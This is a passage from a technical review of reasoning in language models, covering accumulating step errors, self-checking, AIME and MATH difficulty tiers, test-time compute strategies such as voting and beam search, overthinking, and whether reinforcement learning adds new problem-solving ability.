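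The gap never shrinks when measured in logits. Unlike the Rasch model, the formula predicts an extra gain on long problems beyond a uniform improvement. This extra gain is small up to about 20 steps and large after that. The 0.40 logits that Meng and colleagues found on hard programming problems are in the predicted direction and of a plausible size, but contest tiers don't measure the number of steps, so this is weak support at best.

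### Checking and backtracking

A reasoning model could get from 95% to 99% by making fewer mistakes in the first place, or by noticing more of them. Suppose a check catches a wrong step with probability *c* and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes every step that the check rejects. Among the steps it finally accepts, the share that are right is

$$s' = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)(1-c)}$$

If *s* = 0.95 and a check catches four out of five errors, *s'* is 0.99, and the chance of solving a 20-step problem rises from 36% to 81%. The model has to redo only about one step in 25. If the check also rejects a fifth of the correct steps, *s'* is still 0.987, but the model needs about 1.3 attempts per step.

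Backtracking, or returning to an earlier point, lets a model use checks that work only at the end, such as substituting a solution into the original equation. Late checks can require more rework, because the model may have to redo everything. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a 20-step solution takes about three complete attempts on average to get right, and a 60-step solution takes about 22. Checking along the way therefore saves more work on longer problems.

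All of this assumes that the errors, the checks and the repeated attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Because the same model takes each step and checks it, a model that has misread the question or relied on a false theorem is likely to approve its own mistake and repeat it when it retries. If a fifth of its errors are of this kind, affecting 1% of all steps, repeated checking can't raise its accuracy above about 99% per step, and it will still fail nearly half of all 60-step problems. The older models in LiveCodeBench seem to have made many such errors, since they gained so little from ten attempts at each hard problem.

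Later steps can also help by correcting earlier ones, and some reasoning repeatedly refines a single estimate instead of building a chain. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) solved a simple case of this refinement exactly. Their model estimates the unknown weights of a linear equation from examples. At each step, it applies an update rule learned in training to its previous estimate and writes down a new one.

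Each step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix. More steps bring the estimate closer to the truth if the matrix shrinks the error in every direction, but eventually make it worse if the matrix stretches the error in even one direction. In one dimension, a factor of 0.9 leaves 35% of the error after ten steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes the error 2.6 times as large.

Which of these happens depends on how many tasks the model saw in training. With no noise and two examples in the prompt per unknown weight, Takanami and Pehlevan's formula puts the threshold at 3.5 training tasks per unknown. Long reasoning amplifies errors below that threshold, while the error falls exponentially above it. If the prompt has fewer examples than unknowns, it doesn't contain enough information, so the error stops falling before it reaches zero even for a well-trained model. A one-layer network estimating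 numbers is very different from a language model writing a proof, but it shows that a long chain can reduce errors when each step usually corrects them and amplify errors when each step usually adds them.

### Four tiers of AIME problems

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence on both the number of steps and their reliability in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME by how well several models did in eight attempts at each. Four problems were *easy*, meaning that the starting point, a standard model called Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved them more than half the time. Another 10 were *medium*, meaning that versions of the same model with a little reasoning training solved them more than half the time. Four were *extremely hard*, with accuracy below 10%, and the remaining 12 were *hard*.

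The table shows average accuracy for the standard model, three models trained on progressively more chains of thought, and three other models. Of these last three, QwQ-32B was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, STILL-3 can run Python programs while it reasons, and DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and built on a different base model.

| Accuracy in 2025 (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard |
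| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| s1.1 (1,000 examples) | 100.0 | 91.3 | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenThinker (114,000) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| OpenThinker2 (1 million) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 3.1 |
| STILL-3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 72.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

The first thousand examples add 78 percentage points on medium problems and 30 on hard ones, while going from a thousand to a million adds 6 and 33. The largest gain moves to harder problems as the model improves, which we would expect from both the Rasch model and accumulating errors. In logits, the first thousand examples add about 4.2 on medium problems and 3.8 on hard ones, so that improvement is roughly uniform. But the figure for hard problems is uncertain because the standard model's 1.0% is based on one success in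 96 attempts.

Some of the jump on medium problems comes from how the tiers were defined, since a problem counted as medium only if the standard model mostly failed it and lightly trained models mostly solved it. But Sun and colleagues also trained their own models on different examples and got the same result. Accuracy on medium problems was 9% after 100 examples, 59% after 200, 83% after 500 and 93% after 1,000, and it hardly changed after that. Training on only 100 examples lowered accuracy on easy problems from 72% to 41%. They found a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, which was held after the standard model was released.

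The style of the examples mattered much more than their subject. Models trained only on algebra, only on geometry or only on logic puzzles all scored between 87% and 93% on the medium tier, but the examples had to be chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1, which checks and corrects its work at length. Training on a thousand of R1's shortest chains gave worse results, as did training on a thousand chains by one of Google's Gemini models. This suggests that the training mostly taught the model a way of working, and it is some of the better evidence that checking matters. But the experiment can't separate the effect of checking from that of length, because the R1 chains that worked better have more of both.

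On hard problems, accuracy rose gradually, from 28% with 1,000 examples to 48% with 5,000, then stayed around 50% up to 114,000. Choosing examples that resembled the test problems helped less than doubling the number of examples. The model trained on the most examples reached about 65%. Sun and colleagues describe this as a ceiling that only reinforcement learning or a programming tool got past, but they have no result from a larger set to show that accuracy had stopped rising. The two largest sets also came from other teams, so they differed in more than size.

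### Where the hard problems go wrong

Sun and colleagues attribute models' difficulty with the hard tier to errors that accumulate across steps. In one hard-tier problem, a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 is inscribed in a circle. The tangents at two corners meet at a point D, and the line from the third corner, A, to D crosses the circle again at P. The solver must find the length AP. Using coordinates, this means placing the triangle, finding the circle's centre and radius, finding D and P, and then computing the distance. Sun and colleagues divided this work into four subquestions, asked each one separately, and compared the product of the scores with the score on the whole problem.

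| Correct in eight attempts (%) | LIMO | s1.1 | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subquestion 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Subquestion 2 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Subquestion 3 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Subquestion 4 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 87.5 |
| Product of the four | 19.1 | 32.8 | 87.5 |
| Whole problem | 12.5 | 37.5 | 75.0 |

For all three models, the product differs from the actual score by at most 12.5 points, the equivalent of one success in eight attempts. This agreement is encouraging, but a test this small would have missed a fairly large departure from independence.

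The individual rows don't fit a simple version of the formula, in which models lose a little accuracy at each step. The models do almost perfectly on the first three subquestions, and nearly all the difference between QwQ and the other two comes from the fourth. A second problem shows the same pattern. It asks for the distance from a point inside a tetrahedron to each of the four faces, which are all equally far from it. The hard part is calculating the tetrahedron's volume from its edges. LIMO never got the volume right, s1.1 did a quarter of the time, and QwQ always did. All three answered the other two subquestions perfectly. LIMO still solved the whole problem once, so it either found another route or got lucky.

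That volume calculation contains many steps, even though it looks like one. The general method uses a five-by-five determinant with large numbers in it, and a single arithmetic error makes the result wrong. Accumulating errors may therefore still be the cause, but the errors would occur in individual multiplications.

A solver can also avoid the determinant. The tetrahedron's opposite edges are equal, with squared lengths 41, 80 and 89, so it fits inside a rectangular box with its edges as the diagonals of the box's faces. The sides of the box are 4, 5 and 8, since 16 + 25 = 41, 16 + 64 = 80 and 25 + 64 = 89. The tetrahedron fills a third of the box, so its volume is 160/3. A solver who knows this method needs about five short steps. The number of steps in a problem therefore depends on the method, and a model can improve on long problems by working more reliably or by finding a shorter method.

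On the extremely hard tier, accuracy stayed within a point of zero no matter how many examples of R1's reasoning were in the training set. In one of these problems, each corner of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. The simplest approach is to treat each possible number of blue corners as a separate case, but R1 kept trying a more complicated counting method that it often uses for such problems. It could solve the most difficult case, with four blue corners, when given that case alone, but on the full problem it often rushed to a wrong answer after a long chain of thought.

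There are only 256 colourings, so a solver could go through them all, but at 99% accuracy per colouring, the chance of finishing without a mistake is under 8%. A short program can go through them in an instant, which may be why STILL-3, the model that could run Python, scored 25% on this tier while R1 scored 9%.

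## At which difficulty does extra computing at answer time pay off?

Reasoning models are trained differently from standard models and also write far more, so comparing the two mixes both effects. Varying only how much a single model computes per problem isolates the effect of extra computation. Extra computation helps most on problems the model already solves some of the time. It adds little on problems the model nearly always solves, and it rarely helps on problems the model almost never solves. How wide a range of problems benefits depends on whether there is a way to recognise a right answer once the model has produced one.

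### What repeated attempts can reach

If attempts are independent, a problem's solve rate *p* determines its pass@k, which is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Solve rate | pass@4 | pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 94% | about 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.6% |

With 64 attempts, a model has a nearly even chance of solving a problem that it solves 1% of the time per attempt, but it remains very unlikely to solve one with a 0.01% solve rate. It would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance on the second problem. The percentage-point gain over a single attempt is largest for problems with a 37% solve rate when the model gets four attempts, and a 6.4% solve rate when it gets 64. A larger budget therefore helps most on harder problems.

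The order reverses on the logit scale. Going from one attempt to 64 adds about 4.2 logits at a solve rate of 0.01%, 4.5 at 1% and 8.9 at 10%. Making steps more reliable has the opposite effect, adding more logits on longer problems. A batch of checked attempts therefore would not produce an extra gain in logits on hard problems, such as the one Meng and colleagues found in programming.

Applying the formula to a test's average score gives a figure that is too high, because extra attempts don't help with problems the model never solves.

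### Picking out the right attempt

Researchers use pass@k to test what training adds to a model, but for someone who needs an answer, it is only an upper limit on accuracy, because they still have to pick a correct attempt. A programmer can run each attempt against a set of tests, and a proof checker can check formal proofs. Most contest math problems have no such check, so people choose an answer by a vote among the attempts or with a verifier, usually a second network trained to score solutions.

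A vote can fail even when the model is often right. Suppose 30% of attempts give the right answer, 40% give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered over many different answers. Among 64 attempts, the right answer is almost certain to appear, but it wins the vote only about 17% of the time, which is worse than the 30% for a single attempt. With 1,000 attempts, it practically never wins. If the most common wrong answer came up only 20% of the time, the right answer, still at 30%, would win about 87% of votes among 64 attempts.

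Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy on a question tends to 100% if the right answer is the single most common one and to 0% if some wrong answer is more common. No amount of voting can therefore recover questions of the second kind. They also estimated how common such questions are for six models, using mostly school-level tests. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, a wrong answer was the most common one on 28% of questions for Llama-3-8B, 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and 9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

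The same rule means that a method that is better with one attempt can be worse with several. On one school word problem, the first prompt gave the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 35% of the time. The second prompt was right only 60% of the time, but its errors were split evenly between two wrong answers. The first prompt was more accurate with one attempt and with three, but with five the second was ahead, 76.9% to 75.7%.

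### Five tiers of competition problems

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024) is the founding study of how the benefit of extra compute at answer time depends on difficulty. It came out a month before o1. Snell, Lee and colleagues used a version of Google's PaLM 2 to sample 2,048 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, then sorted the problems by solve rate into five tiers of equal size. With that many samples, luck hardly affects which tier a problem lands in. The tiers are specific to PaLM 2, but this matters less than usual because the study compares ways of using one model. The tiers were also better predictors of the benefit of extra compute than MATH's own difficulty levels.

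One way to use the compute was to search with a verifier that scores unfinished solutions. To train it, the researchers had the model complete each partial solution many times and used the share of completions that reached the right answer as the target score. The simplest way to use the verifier is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions, adds up the scores of those that share a final answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. Beam search uses the scores to choose which partial solutions to continue. With a budget of 16, it samples 16 first steps, keeps the best four, continues each of those in four ways, and repeats this until the solutions are complete.

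On the two easiest tiers, beam search got worse as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N did not. Ordinary attempts usually succeed on these problems, so searching harder adds little and creates more chances to exploit the verifier's mistakes. Some of the solutions beam search favoured ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth tiers, where a typical attempt fails, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the fifth tier.

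The other way was to have the model revise its answers. Asking a model to correct itself didn't work well, so Snell and colleagues trained one on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Its accuracy kept improving beyond the number of revisions in its training sequences. But it also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so a vote or a verifier had to choose among the versions.

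With a budget of 128 answers, the model did best on easy problems when it spent the whole budget on one long series of revisions, and on harder problems when it mixed revisions with fresh starts. Snell and colleagues suggest that a first attempt at an easy problem is often nearly right and only needs correcting, while a hard problem may need a different approach.

Choosing the best method for each difficulty tier roughly matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute used to grade the problems by difficulty, which took 2,048 samples per problem. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with less compute.

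### A bigger model or more time to answer

Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times as large that answered only once. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much to run. If the small model receives the same total, it can multiply its answering compute by

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

where *M* is 14 and *R* is the number of tokens the model will write in use divided by the number it read in training. The study used values of 0.16, 0.79 and 22 for *R*, which allow the small model about 258, 63 and 16 times its normal answering compute. A lightly used model can afford a lot of extra thinking per question because its owner has saved so much on training.

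When *R* was low, the small model with extra compute usually did better than the large one on the three easiest tiers, and sometimes on the fourth. On the hardest problems, or when *R* was high, the larger model was generally the better choice. A larger model can raise a solve rate that is close to zero, which extra attempts can't do.

### When the model or the verifier changes

Difficulty tiers of equal size no longer separate easy problems from hard ones once a model does well on most of the test. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B solved 76% of the same 500 MATH problems more than 80% of the time. If they had sorted the problems into fifths, the first three tiers and most of the fourth would have held problems the model already solved reliably. They used fixed thresholds instead, calling a problem easy if the model solved it more than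 50% of the time, medium if it did so 10% to 50% of the time, and hard if less than 10%.

The best method depended on both model size and difficulty tier. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search on harder ones, much as Snell and colleagues had found. For models with 72 billion parameters, best-of-N worked best in every tier. Larger models make fewer mistakes at each step, so they need less steering from a verifier.

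On the 2024 AIME, the verifiers limited accuracy. As the number of attempts rose, pass@k rose a great deal, but the accuracy of the chosen answers improved only moderately, because the models produced right answers that the verifiers didn't pick. Most of these verifiers were trained on other models' solutions, and on MATH some of them did worse than a plain vote. Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft avoided this problem by assuming a perfect checker, so their gains from extra attempts are also an upper limit.

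In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) seem at first to contradict all this. They tested eight open models on the AIME and GPQA Diamond and concluded that the best strategy doesn't depend on difficulty. With plenty of compute, majority voting was always best, and beam search was useless or harmful. On the 2024 AIME, the standard model Qwen3-235B scored 83% with a vote among eight attempts and 33% with beam search.

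But none of their methods used a verifier. Their beam search keeps the continuations to which the model assigns the highest probability, and probable-looking reasoning is often wrong. The result shows that voting is a good default without a verifier, but leaves open whether a good verifier would help more on some difficulty tiers than on others.

### Twenty times the compute on exam questions

Those studies mainly show which method suits which tier. The clearest numbers on the size of the gain in each tier come from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They had Llama 3.1 70B, a standard model, answer 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions 20 times each, and counted questions with a solve rate above 75% as easy and those below 25% as hard. The scores below are averages over all the methods they tried at each level of compute.

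| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chain of thought | 94.4 | 53.0 | 8.4 |
| 1 to 5 times the compute | 95.6 | 58.6 | 13.6 |
| 5 to 10 times | 95.4 | 60.4 | 14.7 |
| 10 to 15 times | 96.0 | 62.1 | 14.2 |
| 15 to 20 times | 96.6 | 61.5 | 17.4 |

At the largest budgets, the gains were 2.2 points on easy questions, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. More than half of the gain on medium and hard questions came with the smallest budget increase. In logits, the gains were about 0.5 on easy questions, 0.35 on medium ones and 0.8 on hard ones, so hard questions still gained most, but medium questions gained least.

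The hard tier's lead is less certain than it looks. If the baseline scores come from the same 20 attempts used to sort the questions, regression to the mean has made the hard tier's baseline too low and the easy tier's too high. If true solve rates were spread evenly, this effect alone would account for nearly 4 of the 9 points. The real share is probably smaller, since many questions are either hopeless or trivial for a given model.

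The hard tier's starting score of 8.4% is also below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options, so the model must be drawn to particular wrong answers. A simple vote tends to favor those answers even more. Two of the methods that Wunderlich and colleagues tested do more than count votes. In a debate, several copies of the model read one another's answers and revise their own. In a "mixture of agents", each new round of copies writes new solutions using the previous round's answers.

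Over all 1,000 questions, one chain of thought scored 64.3%, voting 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture of agents 71.4%. When a single copy criticised and revised its own answer without special training, it scored below the baseline and used more computing. The breakdown by tier doesn't separate the methods, so we don't know how much of the hard tier's gain came from copies reading one another's work.

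### Voting with a reasoning model

A reasoning model checks and revises within a single attempt, so a vote across several attempts might have less to correct. Althoubi (2026) studied this in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by sampling eight answers per problem from eight open models on five tests. Two of the comparisons used the same Qwen3 weights with thinking on and off.

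Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree. If a model gives *n* wrong answers to a problem, $n_a$ of which are the particular answer *a*, the chance that two of them match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For Qwen3-8B, switching thinking on raised this measure from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. It rose in all ten comparisons across the two model sizes and five tests. A model gets different problems wrong with thinking on than with it off, so Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The result was the same in the nine comparisons with enough problems.

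Voting works less well when wrong answers agree, as in the example with one wrong answer at 40%. On MATH-500, voting added only 1.1 points for the reasoning models, against 3.5 for the standard ones, but the reasoning models already scored about 95% and so had less to gain. Althoubi therefore divided each gain by the distance from the single-attempt score to 100%. Voting closed a quarter of that distance for both kinds of model.

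The equality holds only on MATH-500. On the other four tests, voting recovered 16% of the headroom for the reasoning models and 9% for the standard ones. Thinking seems to make errors more alike, which hurts voting, but it also seems to help by leaving fewer problems on which the model is usually wrong. Voting almost never makes the result worse when most attempts are right. For the Qwen3 models, the share of problems with fewer than half the attempts correct was 37% with thinking off and 14% with it on.

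Even so, at least three-quarters of the headroom remained after voting. Althoubi tried to recover more by giving extra weight to answers that showed signs of confidence, such as a high probability or a short chain of thought. None of 280 combinations of method, model and test clearly beat a plain vote, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy on harder questions. In an experiment by Utkarsh Bahuguna that Althoubi cites, it did so on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and 66% for another.

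### Why long answers are so often wrong

Instead of making more attempts, a model can use extra computing for a longer chain of thought, but the simplest evidence on this approach is misleading. In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) tested four OpenAI models on 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, split into four tiers by difficulty rating. GPT-4o scored between 20% and 30% in every branch of mathematics, o1-mini between 40% and 60%, and o3-mini at medium effort above 50%.

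The reasoning models generally did worse and wrote more in higher difficulty tiers. GPT-4o, by contrast, did better in the top tier than in the two middle ones. The improvement from o1-mini to o3-mini didn't come from longer thinking, since at medium effort o3-mini used about as many reasoning tokens as o1-mini.

Within each model, longer answers were more often wrong. Harder problems get longer answers, so some of this is expected, but the pattern remained within each difficulty tier. After controlling for tier and branch of mathematics, Ballon and colleagues estimated that each extra 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. They suggest that models may reason longer on problems they can't solve, or that longer reasoning may create more chances for error.

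The first explanation alone could produce numbers like these. For example, a model might solve one problem in a tier 90% of the time, writing 2,000 tokens, and another in the same tier 30% of the time, writing 10,000. Even if length makes no difference to its chances on either problem, the pooled answers will show accuracy falling by 7.5 points per 1,000 tokens, because four broad tiers can't capture how hard each problem is for that model. The same can happen between two attempts at one problem. An attempt that starts badly runs long as a result, and cutting it short wouldn't make it correct.

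The high-effort setting is a better test because it makes the same model write more on every problem. If 1,000 extra tokens really lowered accuracy by 2 points, accuracy should have fallen sharply when o3-mini more than doubled its reasoning, but it rose by about 4 points. That gain is small, and some of the extra tokens went to problems the model could already solve, but accuracy still moved in the opposite direction from what the correlation suggests. The doubling also explains most of the drop from 1.96 to 0.81, because the same decline in accuracy is now spread over twice as many tokens.

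Agarwal and colleagues reduced the problem by using only questions to which a model had given both short and long answers. They called a question hard if its average accuracy across all eight models was in the lower half, and an answer long if it was longer than that model's median answer. Five of the eight models are shown here.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
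| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B (standard) | 90 | 52 | 51 | 20 |

On easy questions, all eight models were right more often with short answers than with long ones. On hard questions, R1 was the only one of the six reasoning models that was right less often with long answers, while Qwen3-32B was right twice as often with them. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences to training methods, some of which may leave a model unable to keep a long chain of thought coherent.

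Difficulty can still affect this comparison, since a question with seven long answers and one short one is probably harder than a question with one long answer and seven short ones. Qwen3-235B also had to finish within 5,000 tokens and GPT-OSS-120B within 8,000, so some of their long answers may have been wrong only because they reached the limit.

### Right answers lost along the way

Researchers call reasoning "overthinking" when it continues after the model could already have given a correct answer. Overthinking always uses extra tokens, and it lowers accuracy if the model then abandons that answer. To measure it properly, researchers need to interrupt the model or force it to continue, rather than compare answers whose lengths differ for other reasons.

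Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at fixed budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. A model that tried to stop early had to continue, and one that reached the limit had to answer. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on 60 AIME problems rose from 28% at 500 tokens to 54% at 8,000 and 56% at 12,000, then fell to 55% at 16,000. The researchers also report that, as the budget grew, answers began to flip from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right at about 2,000 tokens on the easiest MATH problems and about 8,000 on the hardest.

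It makes sense that easy problems would reach this point sooner, but the two figures deserve little weight because the published flip counts contradict one another. Each AIME count should cover every flip from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so starting at a larger budget should never give a higher count. Yet the published count of harmful flips is 31 starting from 1,000 tokens and 79 starting from 12,000. On 60 problems, 79 harmful flips and 24 helpful ones would also lower accuracy by more than 90 points, but the reported drop is 0.9 points.

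The model's accuracy when it chose its own length also looks wrong. It got only about 55% of 560 problems right, 500 of which came from MATH-500. A much smaller reasoning model scored 86.7% on MATH-500 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off finished chains of thought after every line break and made the model answer at each cut. This shows when the model could first give the right answer and whether it kept that answer.

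| Accuracy (%) | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of problems on which the model had a right answer but didn't keep it. This was 20% to 22% on GPQA and 33% on the AIME. In similar tests on questions with images, the losses were also largest on the benchmarks where models scored lowest. Models seem to lose more right answers on hard problems, though easy problems may reach the turning point sooner.

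The scores in the last column, like pass@k, can't be achieved in practice, because stopping at the first right answer requires knowing the answer. They can also include lucky answers. Qwen3's reasoning on GPQA had about 125 cuts per question on average, and a model that wavers between two of four options will probably land on the right one at some of them. Caldarella and colleagues reply that on the image tests, losses were more common when the model had to write its own answer (24%) than when it chose from a list (11%), the reverse of what blind guessing would produce. That rules out blind guessing as the main cause, but the model may still have considered several plausible answers in turn and passed over the right one without ever having a good reason to prefer it.

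On the image tests, Caldarella and colleagues tried a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer key. They ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row. Compared with letting the model finish, this cut the average length by 70%, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%, and the share of questions on which the model lost a right answer rose from 10% to 14%.

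## Does training for reasoning teach new ways to solve problems, or make existing ones more reliable?

In small open models, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find with enough attempts. The clearest exceptions come from experiments in which a model learned to chain steps it already knew. A long chain of familiar steps can be a solution that the base model would practically never have produced, so teaching new solutions and making existing ones more reliable overlap more than the debate suggests.

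### What each answer predicts

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, it should improve results on problems the base model sometimes solves. Problems the base model never solves should stay unsolved, and with enough attempts per problem it should catch up with the trained model. If training teaches new methods, some of the unsolved problems should become solvable, and the trained model should keep its lead no matter how many attempts both models get. Researchers therefore compare the models' pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, at large values of k.

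It is hard to establish that a model can never solve a problem, because a model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a solve rate of up to about 0.3%. Training can also make a problem solvable without teaching a new method. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the solve rate rises to 12%, even though the base model could already do every step.

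Under either explanation, gains on the very hardest problems are unlikely, because training needs successful attempts and the model rarely solves these problems. With eight attempts per round, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will succeed at least once in about 8% of rounds. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, it will succeed in fewer than one round in a thousand.

### Hundreds of attempts for the base model

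The debate intensified after Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, giving both up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on problems ranging from school word problems to the 2024 AIME.

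The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens to hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Two models trained specifically for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead and lost their lead in the same way. Models trained for programming and for math problems with pictures followed the same pattern, though they usually started from an instruction-tuned model.

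Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, the olympiad-level set, and tested it at intervals:

| Training steps | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

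The first 150 training steps more than doubled the single-attempt scores (pass@1) and hardly changed pass@256, as we would expect if training only made existing solutions more likely. By step 450, pass@1 had risen 68% of the way from the base model's pass@1 to its pass@256 on MATH500, but only 31% of the way on the harder Omni-MATH problems.

The later fall in pass@256 is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve, because the model was probably overfitting to a small training set. At 128 problems per step, it had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times by step 450. Between steps 150 and 450, its pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones. Even so, its pass@256 fell slightly on the training problems too.

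Similarly, the trained models solved few problems that the original models had not. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one the starting model had missed. Chance could explain the few losses, since even an unchanged model can solve a slightly different set of problems in each batch of attempts, but the large overlap is harder to explain that way.

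Another test used perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the tokens in a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems was no higher than on its own typical solutions. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that the base model already contained these reasoning paths. But perplexity averages over all the tokens in a solution. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test can therefore miss an unusual step that would make a method new.

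Meng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MM-Eureka*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that reads images as well as text, on school mathematics. They then compared eight answers per test problem from before and after training. Accuracy rose clearly on problems that the original model had answered correctly at least once, but the number of problems with no correct answer hardly changed.

Eight attempts is a small number, but the test was multiple choice. If each question had four options, eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time, so a model that was wrong all eight times was probably biased toward a particular wrong answer. The training also discarded every problem on which all attempts failed, so the model got no practice on the kind of problem that failed to improve.

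### Right answers by luck

A base model can also catch up at large k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem would hit the correct answer on 64% of problems on average.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On the school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. After removing AIME problems that seemed easy to guess, they found sound solutions from the base model for five of six problems they could judge, and from the trained model for four of six.

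Such checks are harder than they look. The paper reproduces two AIME solutions as correct, one of them to a problem about how many of a town's 900 people own all four of certain items. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, so it reaches the right answer, 73. A strict reader would reject this solution, though a lenient one might accept it because the final equation is valid.

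Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand. On this stricter measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) up to 1,024.

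They also explain how a reward for right answers can improve the reasoning behind them. Suppose a quarter of attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use unsound reasoning and reach it 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.375. Sound attempts get an average advantage of about +1.1 and unsound ones about −0.4, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This works as long as sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning.

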